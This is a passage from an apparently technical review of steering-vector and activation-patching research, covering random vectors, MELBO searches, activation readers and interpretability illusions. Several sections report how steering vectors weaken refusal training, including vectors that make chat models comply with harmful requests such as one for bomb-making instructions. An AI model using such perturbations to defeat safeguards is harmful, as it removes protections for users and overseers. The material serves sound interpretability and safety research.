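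The same formula gives a rough estimate of how well error correction would resist an interference attack. If it held for many directions at once, an even mixture of 2,048 perpendicular features would have to be about 1.6 times as long as a push along one feature to have the same effect when $p = 2.3$, and 3.6 times as long when $p = 3$. At the measured exponent, error correction would hinder such an attack but not prevent it.

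### Random vectors that weaken refusal

Short random vectors have little effect, but long ones can change a model's behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations of several chat models and gave them 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refuse without steering. The compliance rate rose from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. (An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2–27%.) The average rate over 1,000 random vectors and all the requests was 4.6% for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Sparse-autoencoder directions with harmless meanings, such as "brand identity", also averaged 4.6% in Llama.

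These perturbations are large. In Llama, each vector was 0.75 times as long as an average activation, which turns a typical activation by about 37 degrees. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim needed rotations of only 20 to 30 degrees to steer Gemma with contrastive directions. Yet Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell by less than one percentage point, so the vectors had not simply broken the model.

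Korznikov and colleagues found that the 30 most harmful autoencoder directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.027 with a known refusal direction. This could mean that activation space contains many unknown directions that lead to harmful behaviour. The vectors also generalised poorly. The most potent autoencoder direction worked on 35 of the 100 requests, and success on one category of request did little to predict success on another.

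A fragile safeguard explains the results better. The models can already answer the requests, but training has made them refuse. If a perturbation disrupts the refusal, the model can answer as it would any other question, so the vector doesn't need to represent "compliance". Because the models refused everything at baseline, any perturbation that changed whether they refused could only raise the compliance rate. The differences between categories also fit this explanation. With random vectors, Llama complied with 13% of requests about fraud but only 0.1% of those for sexual content, as it would if some refusals took a larger perturbation to disrupt than others.

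This explanation also fits the poor generalisation, if the direction that most weakens refusal differs between requests. In Llama, 387 of the 1,000 random vectors worked on at least five requests, compared with about 490 expected if all vectors were equally potent and each success were independent. The successes therefore look more like chance, with some vectors better than average, than the effect of a few special directions. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports a similar weakening from vectors built for harmless purposes such as JSON formatting. These vectors made the opening words of a refusal less likely.

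Refusal is therefore a poor test case for concept-free routes unless the vector does far better than chance, as the best of Dunefsky and Cohan's optimised vectors did. Writing Python is a better test case because a perturbation that only disrupts a decision would rarely produce a working program.

### What a random control leaves out

Researchers often show that a steering vector beats random vectors of the same length and conclude that its effect is specific to the concept. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *STEERCHECK*, tested how much this comparison can establish. They took a contrastive vector that makes Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users' false statements and compared it with 960 control directions. They scaled every vector to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Vectors of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disturb a model, so equal length is not an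 equal dose. At a fixed divergence $\kappa$, the change in a behaviour score $s$ is approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v\cdot\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^\top F v}},$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how strongly each direction disturbs the output in general. What remains is how well $v$ lines up with the behaviour for the amount of disturbance it causes.

The contrastive vector had a larger effect than all 320 uniformly random directions, but those directions had on average 26.5% of its effect. The linear part of the response cannot explain this average, because a random vector and its negative are equally likely and their linear effects cancel. Some nonlinear part of the response moved the score the same way whichever direction was added, much as any disturbance can weaken refusal. Reversing the contrastive vector, by contrast, reversed its effect almost exactly, from $+4.23$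 to $-3.90$.

Uniformly random directions are nearly perpendicular to the contrastive vector, so a comparison with them does not test vectors that overlap with it slightly. Directions with a cosine similarity to the contrastive vector of about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91%. At a matched dose, a modest overlap with the known concept may therefore be enough to produce most of an optimised vector's effect.

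A stricter control has the opposite problem of sometimes being too similar to the contrastive vector. Luo and colleagues rebuilt that vector after reversing a random selection of the prompt pairs, which should destroy its meaning. The differences between the prompts in each pair then mostly cancel when combined. But if those differences lie largely along the same line, so does the remainder, and normalisation scales it up into a vector close to the original or its opposite. A quarter of these controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the contrastive vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the contrastive vector, and all four had cosines above 0.8 with it. Differences between unrelated texts, like those in the exponent study, should largely avoid this problem because they don't reuse the concept's own pairs.

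The measurements of effect against cosine cover one behaviour at one layer of one model, and they pool directions that also differ in ways other than their cosine.

### The most sensitive directions

If the most sensitive directions were the model's main features, steering along them should give strong and coherent control. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, tested this prediction for contrastive vectors in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They chose a token that signals the desired behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and defined the loss $L(v)$ as the average negative log-probability of that token when steering with the vector $v$. The matrix of second derivatives, $\nabla_v^2 L$, measures how sharply the loss curves along each direction. Its largest part depends on how strongly the later layers turn a small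 perturbation into changes in the output probabilities. They call the 15 directions with the greatest curvature "sharp".

Sharp directions made up only 1–5% of a contrastive vector's squared length. Steering with this part alone shifted the first token away from the desired behaviour on 53–100% of inputs across all 36 combinations of model, task and layer. The lower end of that range is unremarkable, since random directions did the same on 60–86% of inputs in most conditions. The effect of removing the sharp part is more convincing. The remaining vector had a cosine above 0.97 with the original, but it steered longer texts better than the original did in all 25 tests. On Llama, it disturbed the next-token probabilities a quarter to a third as much.

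Azizi and colleagues conclude that sharp directions are "noise, not signal". Reversing the sharp part did not produce coherent opposite behaviour, whereas reversing the cleaned vector did. Real models evidently have directions in which small pushes cause large, erratic changes, as linear sensitivity predicts. But these changes do not closely resemble the effects of the optimised vectors that make a model write coherent code. The curvature analysis also concerns small pushes, while a search for steering vectors concerns large ones, so the two may select quite different directions.

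The sharp directions overlapped with the directions of greatest natural variation no more than expected by chance. This is not enough to tell whether the sharp directions are artefacts, because a non-robust feature would also have small natural variation and a large effect, and might be too closely tied to particular inputs to steer text coherently.

### Why a feature and a dormant pathway can respond alike

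A response curve shows what later layers do when an activation moves, but not whether natural activations ever move that way. Consider two later neurons with perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, each of which switches on only when the activation has moved a distance $b$ along that neuron's direction. Suppose no ordinary text moves it that far, so both directions are dormant pathways. A push along $u_1$ produces a plateau up to length $b$ and then a sudden response. An even mixture of the two directions has to reach length $1.41\,b$ before either neuron switches on, which corresponds to an infinite exponent. By every measure in this section, these dormant directions look more like features than any contrastive direction does.

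Something similar may occur in practice. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They conclude that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

A flat curve is also ambiguous, because a short push along a real feature can stay within the plateau, and a feature that matters only in certain contexts may have no effect in the 30 sampled texts.

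## Search experiments: many different vectors that produce one behaviour

Gradient searches from different starting points sometimes find different vectors that have nearly the same effect on a model's text. The model may have many features for one behaviour, or a space of thousands of dimensions may simply give the search many directions to try. In the best-documented case, hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors each make a small chat model write code.

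### How the search works

The code vectors come from Mack and Turner's method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, usually called MELBO. It has five steps:

1. Choose a prompt, an early layer and a later layer (6 and 10, for example), and record the later activations without steering.
2. Draw a random vector and set its length to $R$.
3. Add the vector at the early layer, at every token position, and measure how far the later activations move.
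4. Adjust the vector by gradient ascent to increase this movement, keeping its length at $R$, until the movement stops growing.
5. Generate text with the finished vector and read it.

For a single prompt, the search maximises

$$\sum_t \lVert h_t(v) - h_t(0)\rVert^p,$$

where $h_t(v)$ is the later activation at token $t$ when the vector $v$ is added. The usual choice is $p = 2$. A larger $p$ favours vectors that change a few positions a great deal. The researcher can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, which Mack and Turner found useful for getting varied behaviours from larger models.

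The result depends heavily on the vector's length, $R$. Short vectors do little and very long ones produce gibberish, but in most of the cases Mack and Turner tried, some length in between gave fluent text that differed from the model's normal answer. Random vectors of the same length usually just reworded the answer, if they changed it at all. Mack and Turner attribute the difference to deep networks damping most disturbances from layer to layer.

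Most finished vectors were uninteresting. Of 32 perpendicular vectors found for Qwen-14B-Chat using one request for dangerous instructions, most only changed how the model worded its refusal. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and two others made it comply more directly. Subtracting one of the last two made the model refuse harmless questions, such as how to tie one's shoes.

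Some vectors clearly engage an ordinary skill. One vector, found using a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base work through problems step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. A vector that only disturbed the model's computation would be unlikely to improve its accuracy like this.

### More than 800 perpendicular code vectors

A follow-up experiment in 2024 began with a MELBO vector $v$ of length 7 that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python when added at layer 8. The experiment searched for other layer-8 vectors with the same effect. Let $M(u)$ be the layer-16 activation, averaged over the prompt's tokens, when the vector $u$ is added. The search minimised the distance between $M(u)$ and $M(v)$. After every step, it removed the components of $u$ along $v$ and the vectors already found, so all the vectors were perpendicular to one another.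 They could be any length.

This model's activations have 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,048 such vectors can exist. The search produced 1,558 before their lengths shrank to zero. Most of the evidence that they work comes from reading the output on one prompt, a request for bomb-making instructions, which the unsteered model refuses. When steered with the early vectors, the model instead wrote a Python class named after the bomb. The vectors reportedly had similar effects on other prompts.

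The quality of the outputs declined gradually along the sequence. The 893rd vector produced something like JavaScript, and the 894th a refusal followed by a scrap of pseudocode. From about the 1,032nd, most outputs were plain refusals or plain compliance, and from about the 1,300th nearly all were refusals. A second measure, the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities under each new vector and under the original, stayed close to zero until around the 700th vector and then became erratic, but it covers only the token right after the prompt. The figure of "more than 800" is therefore an estimate from reading the outputs, not the result of a fixed test.

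The new vectors were also much longer than the original, with lengths of about 20. Several of them stopped working altogether when shortened to 7, and the model went back to refusing.

The same search also found long sequences when started from three other MELBO vectors. There seem to be about 800 vectors that make the model answer as an alien species and about 800 that make it pose a science or mathematics problem.

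### Whether the vectors share one direction

The simplest explanation is that the model has a single code direction $d$ and that every working vector contains some of it. For mutually perpendicular vectors, geometry limits how much. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and $d$ also has length 1, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i\cdot d)^2 \le 1,$$

because the terms are the squared lengths of separate perpendicular parts of $d$. If all $n$ vectors have the same cosine similarity $c$ with $d$, then $c \le 1/\sqrt n$. A cosine of 0.3 allows only 11 vectors. Eight hundred vectors can share a cosine of at most 0.035.

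A cosine that small does not rule out a shared direction, since a vector of length 20 would still push the activation $20 \times 0.035 \approx 0.7$ along $d$. A shared direction would also explain why the new vectors have to be long. But if a push of 0.7 is enough, about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 should also succeed, since in 2,048 dimensions such a vector typically has a component of about 0.44 along any given direction. Mack and Turner's random vectors rarely did more than reword an answer, but they were only as long as the vectors from the original searches. Testing random vectors of length 20 would show whether a push of 0.7 is enough, provided that the rest of a random vector doesn't disrupt the model.

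Averaging the vectors gives a sharper test. The average of several vectors pushes as far along $d$ as a typical member, while their unrelated parts partly cancel. If the response depended only on the push along $d$, the average should work at least as well as its members. But the average of the first 20 vectors produced an ordinary refusal. The average of three made the model comply without writing code, and the average of two gave code on some runs and a refusal on others.

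This test may have been unfair because the averages were too short. The average of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length 20 has length $20/\sqrt n$, or about 4.5 for 20 vectors, and even single vectors fail at length 7. When the averages were multiplied by $\sqrt n$ to restore them to length 20, they produced code. The lengthened averages worked less consistently for the alien, science and compliance vectors.

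Given this reply, one can still hold that the vectors' effects combine, but not that there is a single direction with a linear response. The table gives each push relative to the push from one full-length vector.

| Perturbation | Length | Push along a shared direction | Squared length, relative to one vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 20 | 1 | 1 | Code |
| One vector, shortened | 7 | 0.35 | 0.12 | Refusal |
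| Average of 2 | 14.1 | 1 | 0.50 | Code on some runs |
| Average of 3 | 11.5 | 1 | 0.33 | Compliance without code |
| Average of 20 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.05 | Refusal |
| Average of $n$, lengthened | 20 | $\sqrt n$ | 1 | Code |

The push along a shared direction is the same for one vector and for the plain averages, yet the outputs differ. The outputs follow the squared length much more closely than they follow this push, as we would expect if each vector contributes separately and its contribution grows roughly with the square of its size.

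Hundreds of independent switches, each with its own threshold, would not fit these results either. In a lengthened average of 20 vectors, each vector has a length of only 4.5, which is too short to work alone, so the contributions must add up somewhere. Similarly, in the exponent test, mixtures of MELBO vectors had nearly as much effect as single ones.

A linear map would also imply that a much shorter vector could produce the same effect, which seems wrong. If layers 9 to 16 were linear and each of the 800 vectors moved the layer-16 activation by the same amount, the average of all 800 would do so too, with a length of only 0.7. The original search would then have missed a vector with the same effect as its own and a tenth of the length. This is very unlikely, because the 20-vector average failed even though it is more than six times as long as the 800-vector average.

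### Many entrances to one later state

A later analysis of the same vectors compared the layer-16 activations under different code vectors, using a harmless prompt about feeding a cat. Although the vectors were perpendicular at layer 8, the activations they led to at layer 16 were nearly parallel. The similarity fell towards the end of the sequence, where the vectors also stopped producing code. Random vectors led to layer-16 activations with low similarity to one another.

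The search optimised for layer-16 activations that matched a target, so some agreement is built in. But it did this on a different prompt, and matched only the average over tokens. The vectors therefore seem to lead to one downstream representation, which then produces code as it normally would. This doesn't show whether an ordinary request for code leads to the same representation, because the target came from an optimised vector rather than from such a request.

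This weakens the suggestion that each vector represents a different token common in code and the model continues from that token, because different tokens should have different effects at layer 16. Another suggestion is that the model stores common concepts redundantly so that it can use the copy that interferes least with whatever else is active. If so, common behaviours should have more vectors than rare ones, but there seem to be about as many vectors for answering as an alien species as for writing code.

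The search also forced the vectors to be perpendicular. An extension of MELBO that learns many vectors at once, without this constraint on the final ones, found 240 out of 512 that weakened refusal in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. Their absolute cosine similarity averaged 0.36, far above chance. Each vector was scored by how much the model favoured "Sure" over "Sorry" as its first word. Individual scores averaged 7.9 and the best was 14.2, while the mean of all 240 vectors, rescaled to the same length, scored 9.8. If each vector were one true direction plus independent noise, that mean should have outscored them all. However, many of the 240 may only disrupt a fragile safeguard, as with the random vectors that weaken refusal.

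### Why behaviour cannot pick out one vector

Perpendicular vectors can have identical effects even in a small linear system. Suppose the later layers' output depends only on the sum of two coordinates. The vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular, but adding either one changes the output by the same amount. Adding $(1+t,\,-t)$ has the same effect for any $t$.

Venkatesh and Kurapath formalise this non-identifiability with the matrix $J$ of the output scores' rates of change. The algebra is sound, but how widely the result applies depends on how many directions $J$ maps to zero on every prompt. The proof also covers only the linear approximation, but the code vectors work at lengths where the response is plainly not linear.

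They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at the middle layer towards formality, politeness, positive sentiment, truthfulness or agreeableness. They built each contrastive vector from 50 pairs of prompts and added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to it. They generated text for 100 new prompts and had separate classifiers score the trait. They compared the scores with and without the addition using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, a value below 0.2 is negligible.

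With ten random additions per trait, the average difference was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. A larger test with 50 additions gave averages from 0.08 to 0.29, with sentiment the most affected. When Venkatesh and Kurapath extended the tests to other topics and genres, most differences stayed small or moderate, but those for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, though it could equally be a real effect.

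The raw output scores support this interpretation less well. The added vector, which was as long as the steering vector, changed the next-token scores by 85–105% as much as steering had in Qwen and 54–84% as much in Llama, so it clearly affected the later layers' computation.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that adding a perpendicular vector changed the scores only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing the steering vector with a random one. But replacement also removes the steering vector, so it makes two changes. If these are unrelated and equally large, Pythagoras' theorem gives a ratio of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$ even without any ignored directions. The five Qwen values lie between 0.67 and 0.73. The same formula mostly explains Llama's lower values, because the added vector had less effect than steering in that model.

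Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the ignored space has a related problem. They collected activations on 200 prompts, counted the directions along which these varied noticeably (about 60 of 4,096 in Llama and 116–139 of 2,048 in Qwen), and treated the rest as inert. But if each prompt contributes one activation, the activations can't vary along more than 199 directions, so most of the space would show no variation whatever the model did. More importantly, some of the directions without variation may be dormant pathways, which are not inert. They acknowledge that they did not check whether the directions without natural variation are the ones that $J$ ignores.

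The remaining result is narrower but still useful. Adding a random vector can change the output a good deal without shifting a particular trait much on average, so trait scores alone can't determine which vector was added.

Averages over prompts can also hide opposite effects. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that the part of a steering vector perpendicular to the ideal path often affects the result, and differently for each prompt. They take the ideal path to be the line from the current state to a fluent state that expresses the target concept. Because concepts overlap, a perpendicular deviation strengthens some and weakens others. Steering takes effect sooner if the deviation strengthens the target concept more than its competitors; otherwise, the competitors delay or suppress the effect. Two vectors with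 the same cosine to the ideal path can therefore give different results on the same prompt.

Their theory places each prompt in an idealised space where every point corresponds to one output, but they report the predicted pattern for 100 concepts in several models. In this theory, a researcher can estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help or hinder on a given prompt. The 800 code vectors may therefore have the same effect on the prompts people happened to read but different effects on others.

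### Vectors optimised to convince an activation reader

MELBO searches for vectors that cause a large downstream change, but a search can instead look for a vector that another model interprets as a concept. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer plain-language questions about a model's activations. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights, and it receives the activations in reserved positions of its prompt.

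*Dreaming Vectors* used such a reader for Gemma-2-9B-it. It used gradient search to find a vector that made the reader answer "Bird" with more than 99% probability when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about. It then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to the original model at layer 21. When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector, it listed five birds.

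The experimenter roughly estimated that most of the examples showed the intended effect about 40% of the time. Some vectors caused incoherence, and one meant to signal a male user also made the model reply in Dutch. A vector for a male user worked only when subtracted, although the reader had interpreted it as "man" when it was added.

The reader also recognised contrastive vectors for the same concepts, but nearly all the vectors found by search had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with them. However, a vector of length 300 with a cosine similarity of 0.05 still has a component of 15 along the contrastive direction.

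A second search added a penalty for changing the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. It found another "bird" vector that scored just as well with the reader but changed the final layer much less, with a mean squared change of 1.5 compared with 52 for the first vector. With this vector added at a strength of 300 or 500, the model named no birds. At 1,000, its output became repetitive but still did not mention birds. The difference between the two vectors persisted in three runs, though the second search worked reliably only for birds.

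The reader's answer therefore does not by itself establish that a vector will act on the original model as that concept. The successful vectors are also hard to interpret, because the reader is nearly the same network as the original model. A vector might push the reader directly towards the word "bird" and have a similar effect on the original model through the weights they share. The experimenter thinks this is unlikely, because the reader receives the vector at layer 1 and the original model receives it at layer 21, and representations differ between those layers. However, the experimenter had no reader built from another model to test this.

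A reader's failure to report a concept also does not prove that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the reader can put it into words, and describes readers with blind spots for particular concepts. A vector that such a reader does not recognise may still produce the behaviour through a concept.

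### What the number of vectors implies

Linear sensitivity predicts that very many vectors will work, which is consistent with the number of code vectors. The averaging results are evidence against the simplest form of linear sensitivity. Any account based on many dimensions must also include the nonlinear layers that combine the vectors' contributions.

Interference fits the details somewhat better. If the vectors act through small contributions from many later units, they can be perpendicular at layer 8 and still have nearly parallel effects at layer 16. They would also need to be long, because a shorter vector's contributions would stay below the units' thresholds. However, none of the experiments traced these units.

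There would have to be hundreds of dormant pathways for each of several unrelated behaviours. This could happen if later layers respond to many directions that natural activations seldom use, because a search with no limit on vector length could combine those responses to imitate almost any layer-16 activation. The similar counts for code, aliens and science problems suggest that the number depends more on layers 9 to 16 than on any concept. A control would be to run the same search with a meaningless target, such as the layer-16 activation that a random vector produces. If that search also found about 800 perpendicular vectors, the number found for code would not be evidence about how the model represents code.

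The non-robust-features account applies to these vectors only if natural activations vary along them in a way that predicts code. The arithmetic that limits the cosines also limits the correlations with code. If the projections on 800 vectors are uncorrelated with one another across natural texts, their squared correlations with code can sum to at most 1, so a typical correlation is at most 0.035. Tests of one vector at a time could easily miss correlations this weak. A test of all 800 together would be hard to interpret, because they span 39% of this model's activation space, and almost any set that large would contain information about code. A fair test would have to compare the code vectors with 800 random perpendicular directions, on texts that the search never used.

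## Intervention experiments: whether the effect uses the model's ordinary pathway

A perturbation can produce a behaviour through components that are not involved when ordinary text produces it. Whether a direction acts through the model's ordinary pathway is the hardest of the three questions about it to answer, because the output can look the same either way. Most of the evidence comes from activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another.

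Let a base prompt produce the activation $h_b$ and a source prompt produce $h_s$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h' = h_b + \big(v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h_b\big)\,v,$$

so the activation takes the source's value along $v$ and otherwise stays the same. A steering vector can have any length, but a patch moves the activation only as far as the two natural activations differ along $v$. A successful patch therefore seems to show that natural activations vary along $v$ and that the model uses this variation.

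### A network with three hidden units

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small linear network in which this inference fails. It turns an input number $x$ into the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x.$$

Unit 1 varies with the input, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 has a large weight but is always zero. Unit 3 does the work. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching gives these results:

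| Direction patched | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 together, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the two natural activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$ along the direction, so the patch adds 2 to unit 1 and 2 to unit 2. The change in unit 1 doesn't affect the output, but the change in unit 2 is doubled, which brings the output to 5, the same value as replacing unit 3 would give. The difference along the direction comes from unit 1, while the output changes through unit 2, so patching either unit alone would not have worked. Adding a vector directly doesn't require unit 1, since adding 2 to unit 2 also gives 5.

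A search for the strongest patch of this kind will weight the two parts equally, because patching along the direction $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha, 0)$ changes unit 2 in proportion to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

### Splitting a direction into what later layers read and ignore

The hidden units of an MLP affect the rest of a transformer only through the layer's output matrix $W$. Makelov and colleagues therefore split a direction in the hidden units into two perpendicular parts,

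$$v = v_{\mathrm{read}} + v_{\mathrm{ignored}}, \qquad W v_{\mathrm{ignored}} = 0,$$

and patch along $v_{\mathrm{read}}$ alone. If the effect disappears, it depended on variation that the later layers cannot see. In GPT-2 Small, $W$ maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so the later layers ignore at least 2,304 dimensions.

The test used sentences like "When Mary and John went out, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 Small correctly completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task.

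Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradients to find a direction that, when patched, makes the model answer as if the names had swapped places. They measured the drop in the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. A drop of 100% removes the model's preference, and a larger drop reverses it.

| What the patch replaces | MLP hidden units, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
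|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The part that later components read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

One direction in the MLP appeared to carry almost half of the signal. Yet replacing all the hidden units, which includes that direction, made the model slightly more confident of the right name. The direction in the residual stream behaved differently, because most of its effect survived the split and replacing the whole activation also worked. (No part of the residual stream is invisible to every later component, so for the second column the researchers used what the three main name-copying heads read.)

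A further control is harder to reconcile with a learned representation. Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, searched again for a direction, and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. The new direction had an even larger effect than the original. It could have depended only on the signal that reached the layer and on the later heads that could respond to the layer's output, not on anything this MLP had learned.

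The patch acted through the usual name-copying heads but reached them by an unusual route. After the patch, the MLP's output varied strongly along the direction that those heads read, which it had barely done before.

The same problem affects attempts to locate where a model stores facts. Makelov and colleagues found that patching along certain directions in many of GPT-2-XL's MLP layers made the model give another landmark's location, but the effect vanished when they patched only the part of each direction that later layers read. They showed that such a patch corresponds closely to a small edit of the layer's weights, which may explain why fact-editing methods can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

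### Whether these effects are illusions

Makelov and colleagues call such results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first show that the test can reject the three-unit network's real mechanism. The output depends only on the component along $(0, 2, 1)$, so unit 3 splits into a part that affects the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and a part that does not, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$. Patching with only the first part moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

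By the same arithmetic, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one. This calculation leaves the read part at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, both directions keep their full effect, because the output reads only one direction. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but in this network it removes the effect they describe. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the two directions here, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that a genuine representation may lie partly in the ignored space.

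Makelov and colleagues also concede that the labels they give to directions in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. After a rotation of the hidden layer, the misleading direction becomes the one that carries the signal, and the other two become a disconnected direction and a dormant one. Their argument against the GPT-2 direction depends on treating the MLP and the residual stream as separate components with different functions.

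Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is small. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that the logit difference can be misleading, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 roughly halves it. But GPT-2's average logit difference here was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, so halving the logit difference is a substantial change, even if the correct name usually remains more likely.

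They also found that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Patching along learned directions changed the answer in about 11% of cases at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention module and 69% after the whole layer. Both groups therefore think GPT-2 does not ordinarily use the MLP for this purpose.

The remaining disagreement is partly about terminology. Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", and they are right that it would reveal a real property of the weights. But the control with random weights shows that this property may have little to do with what the model learned. A latent connection is therefore not enough to show that optimising a vector has uncovered an overlooked feature.

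### Harmless and pernicious departures

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that several common interventions move activations away from their natural distribution. These included patches built from mean differences, reconstructions by sparse autoencoders, and DAS. A departure $v$ is harmless if the later computation $\psi$ gives the same result with or without it,

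$$\psi(h+v) = \psi(h),$$

for every activation $h$ under consideration. It is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected behaviour, or causes a change that the test prompts don't reveal.

The three-unit network contains both a harmless and a pernicious case. Its natural activations all have the form $(x, 0, x)$. The patch to unit 3 uses the real mechanism, but it still produces an activation that no input could, $(1, 0, 5)$. This is harmless because it differs from the natural activation $(5, 0, 5)$ only in unit 1, which the output ignores. The misleading patch produces $(3, 2, 1)$, which works only because unit 2 is no longer zero. Yet the harmless activation is farther from the nearest natural activation, at a Euclidean distance of 2.83 compared with 2.45 for the pernicious one.

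Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim being made. A hidden pathway undermines a claim about the model's ordinary computation, but not the claim that a vector can control the model's behaviour.

### Planted pathways

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the pernicious kind by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway had 24 units, with thresholds just above the highest value that any benchmark prompt reached, so the models' decisions on these prompts stayed the same. An intervention could still push the units past their thresholds. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to tell whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

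The experiments consisted of 1,405,500 interventions on two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" to match a subject, and choosing "he" or "she". Several detectors were scored on how well they separated successes that depended on a planted pathway from genuine ones. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover all models and both tasks.

| Detector | Some neurons leave their natural range | Every neuron stays in range |
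|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Limiting later neurons to their natural range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| The same, after moving later activations towards nearby natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance often performed worse than chance, as in the three-unit example. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways let small, typical-looking changes alter the decision, while genuine successes often needed larger changes.

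The better methods for detecting an unusual pathway rerun the intervention while holding each MLP neuron in later layers within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, then measure how much of the intervention's effect on the decision disappears. They work well when the pathway drives individual neurons to unusual values, but are much less reliable when only the combination of values is unusual.

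DAS often found the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with the more visible kinds, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on them. On subject–verb agreement, where the models' natural signal is stronger, the share ranged from under 1% to 76%. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers cut the share on the pronoun task from nearly all to under 5%, and DAS still succeeded on 87–89% of examples. A gradient search will therefore use an artificial pathway that is easy enough to exploit, but a suitable penalty can redirect the search.

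These pathways were planted to be effective, so their frequent use doesn't show that similar ones are common in ordinary models. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. The main exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when the search had to avoid the most obvious directions. On subject–verb agreement, 49 of 154 successes in one setting relied on out-of-range activity. The model also uses the neurons involved on natural inputs.

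The low figure could leave out many wrong-mechanism successes. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of those that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that kept every neuron in range. The check also covered only MLP neurons at the final token position, so it could miss a route through attention.

To adapt the method to the code vectors, a researcher could record the later neurons' ranges while the model writes code on request, hold the neurons within those ranges during steering, and check whether the model still writes code. Liu and Chen did not test vectors of this kind.

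### How the training objective inflates an effect

In Makelov and colleagues' results, even the well-supported direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole activation: 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how a part can outdo the whole. Let $\Delta = h_s - h_b$, and let $w$ be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activation. To a first approximation, replacing the whole activation changes the score by $w\cdot\Delta$, and patching along a unit direction $d$ changes it by

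$$(w\cdot d)(d\cdot\Delta).$$

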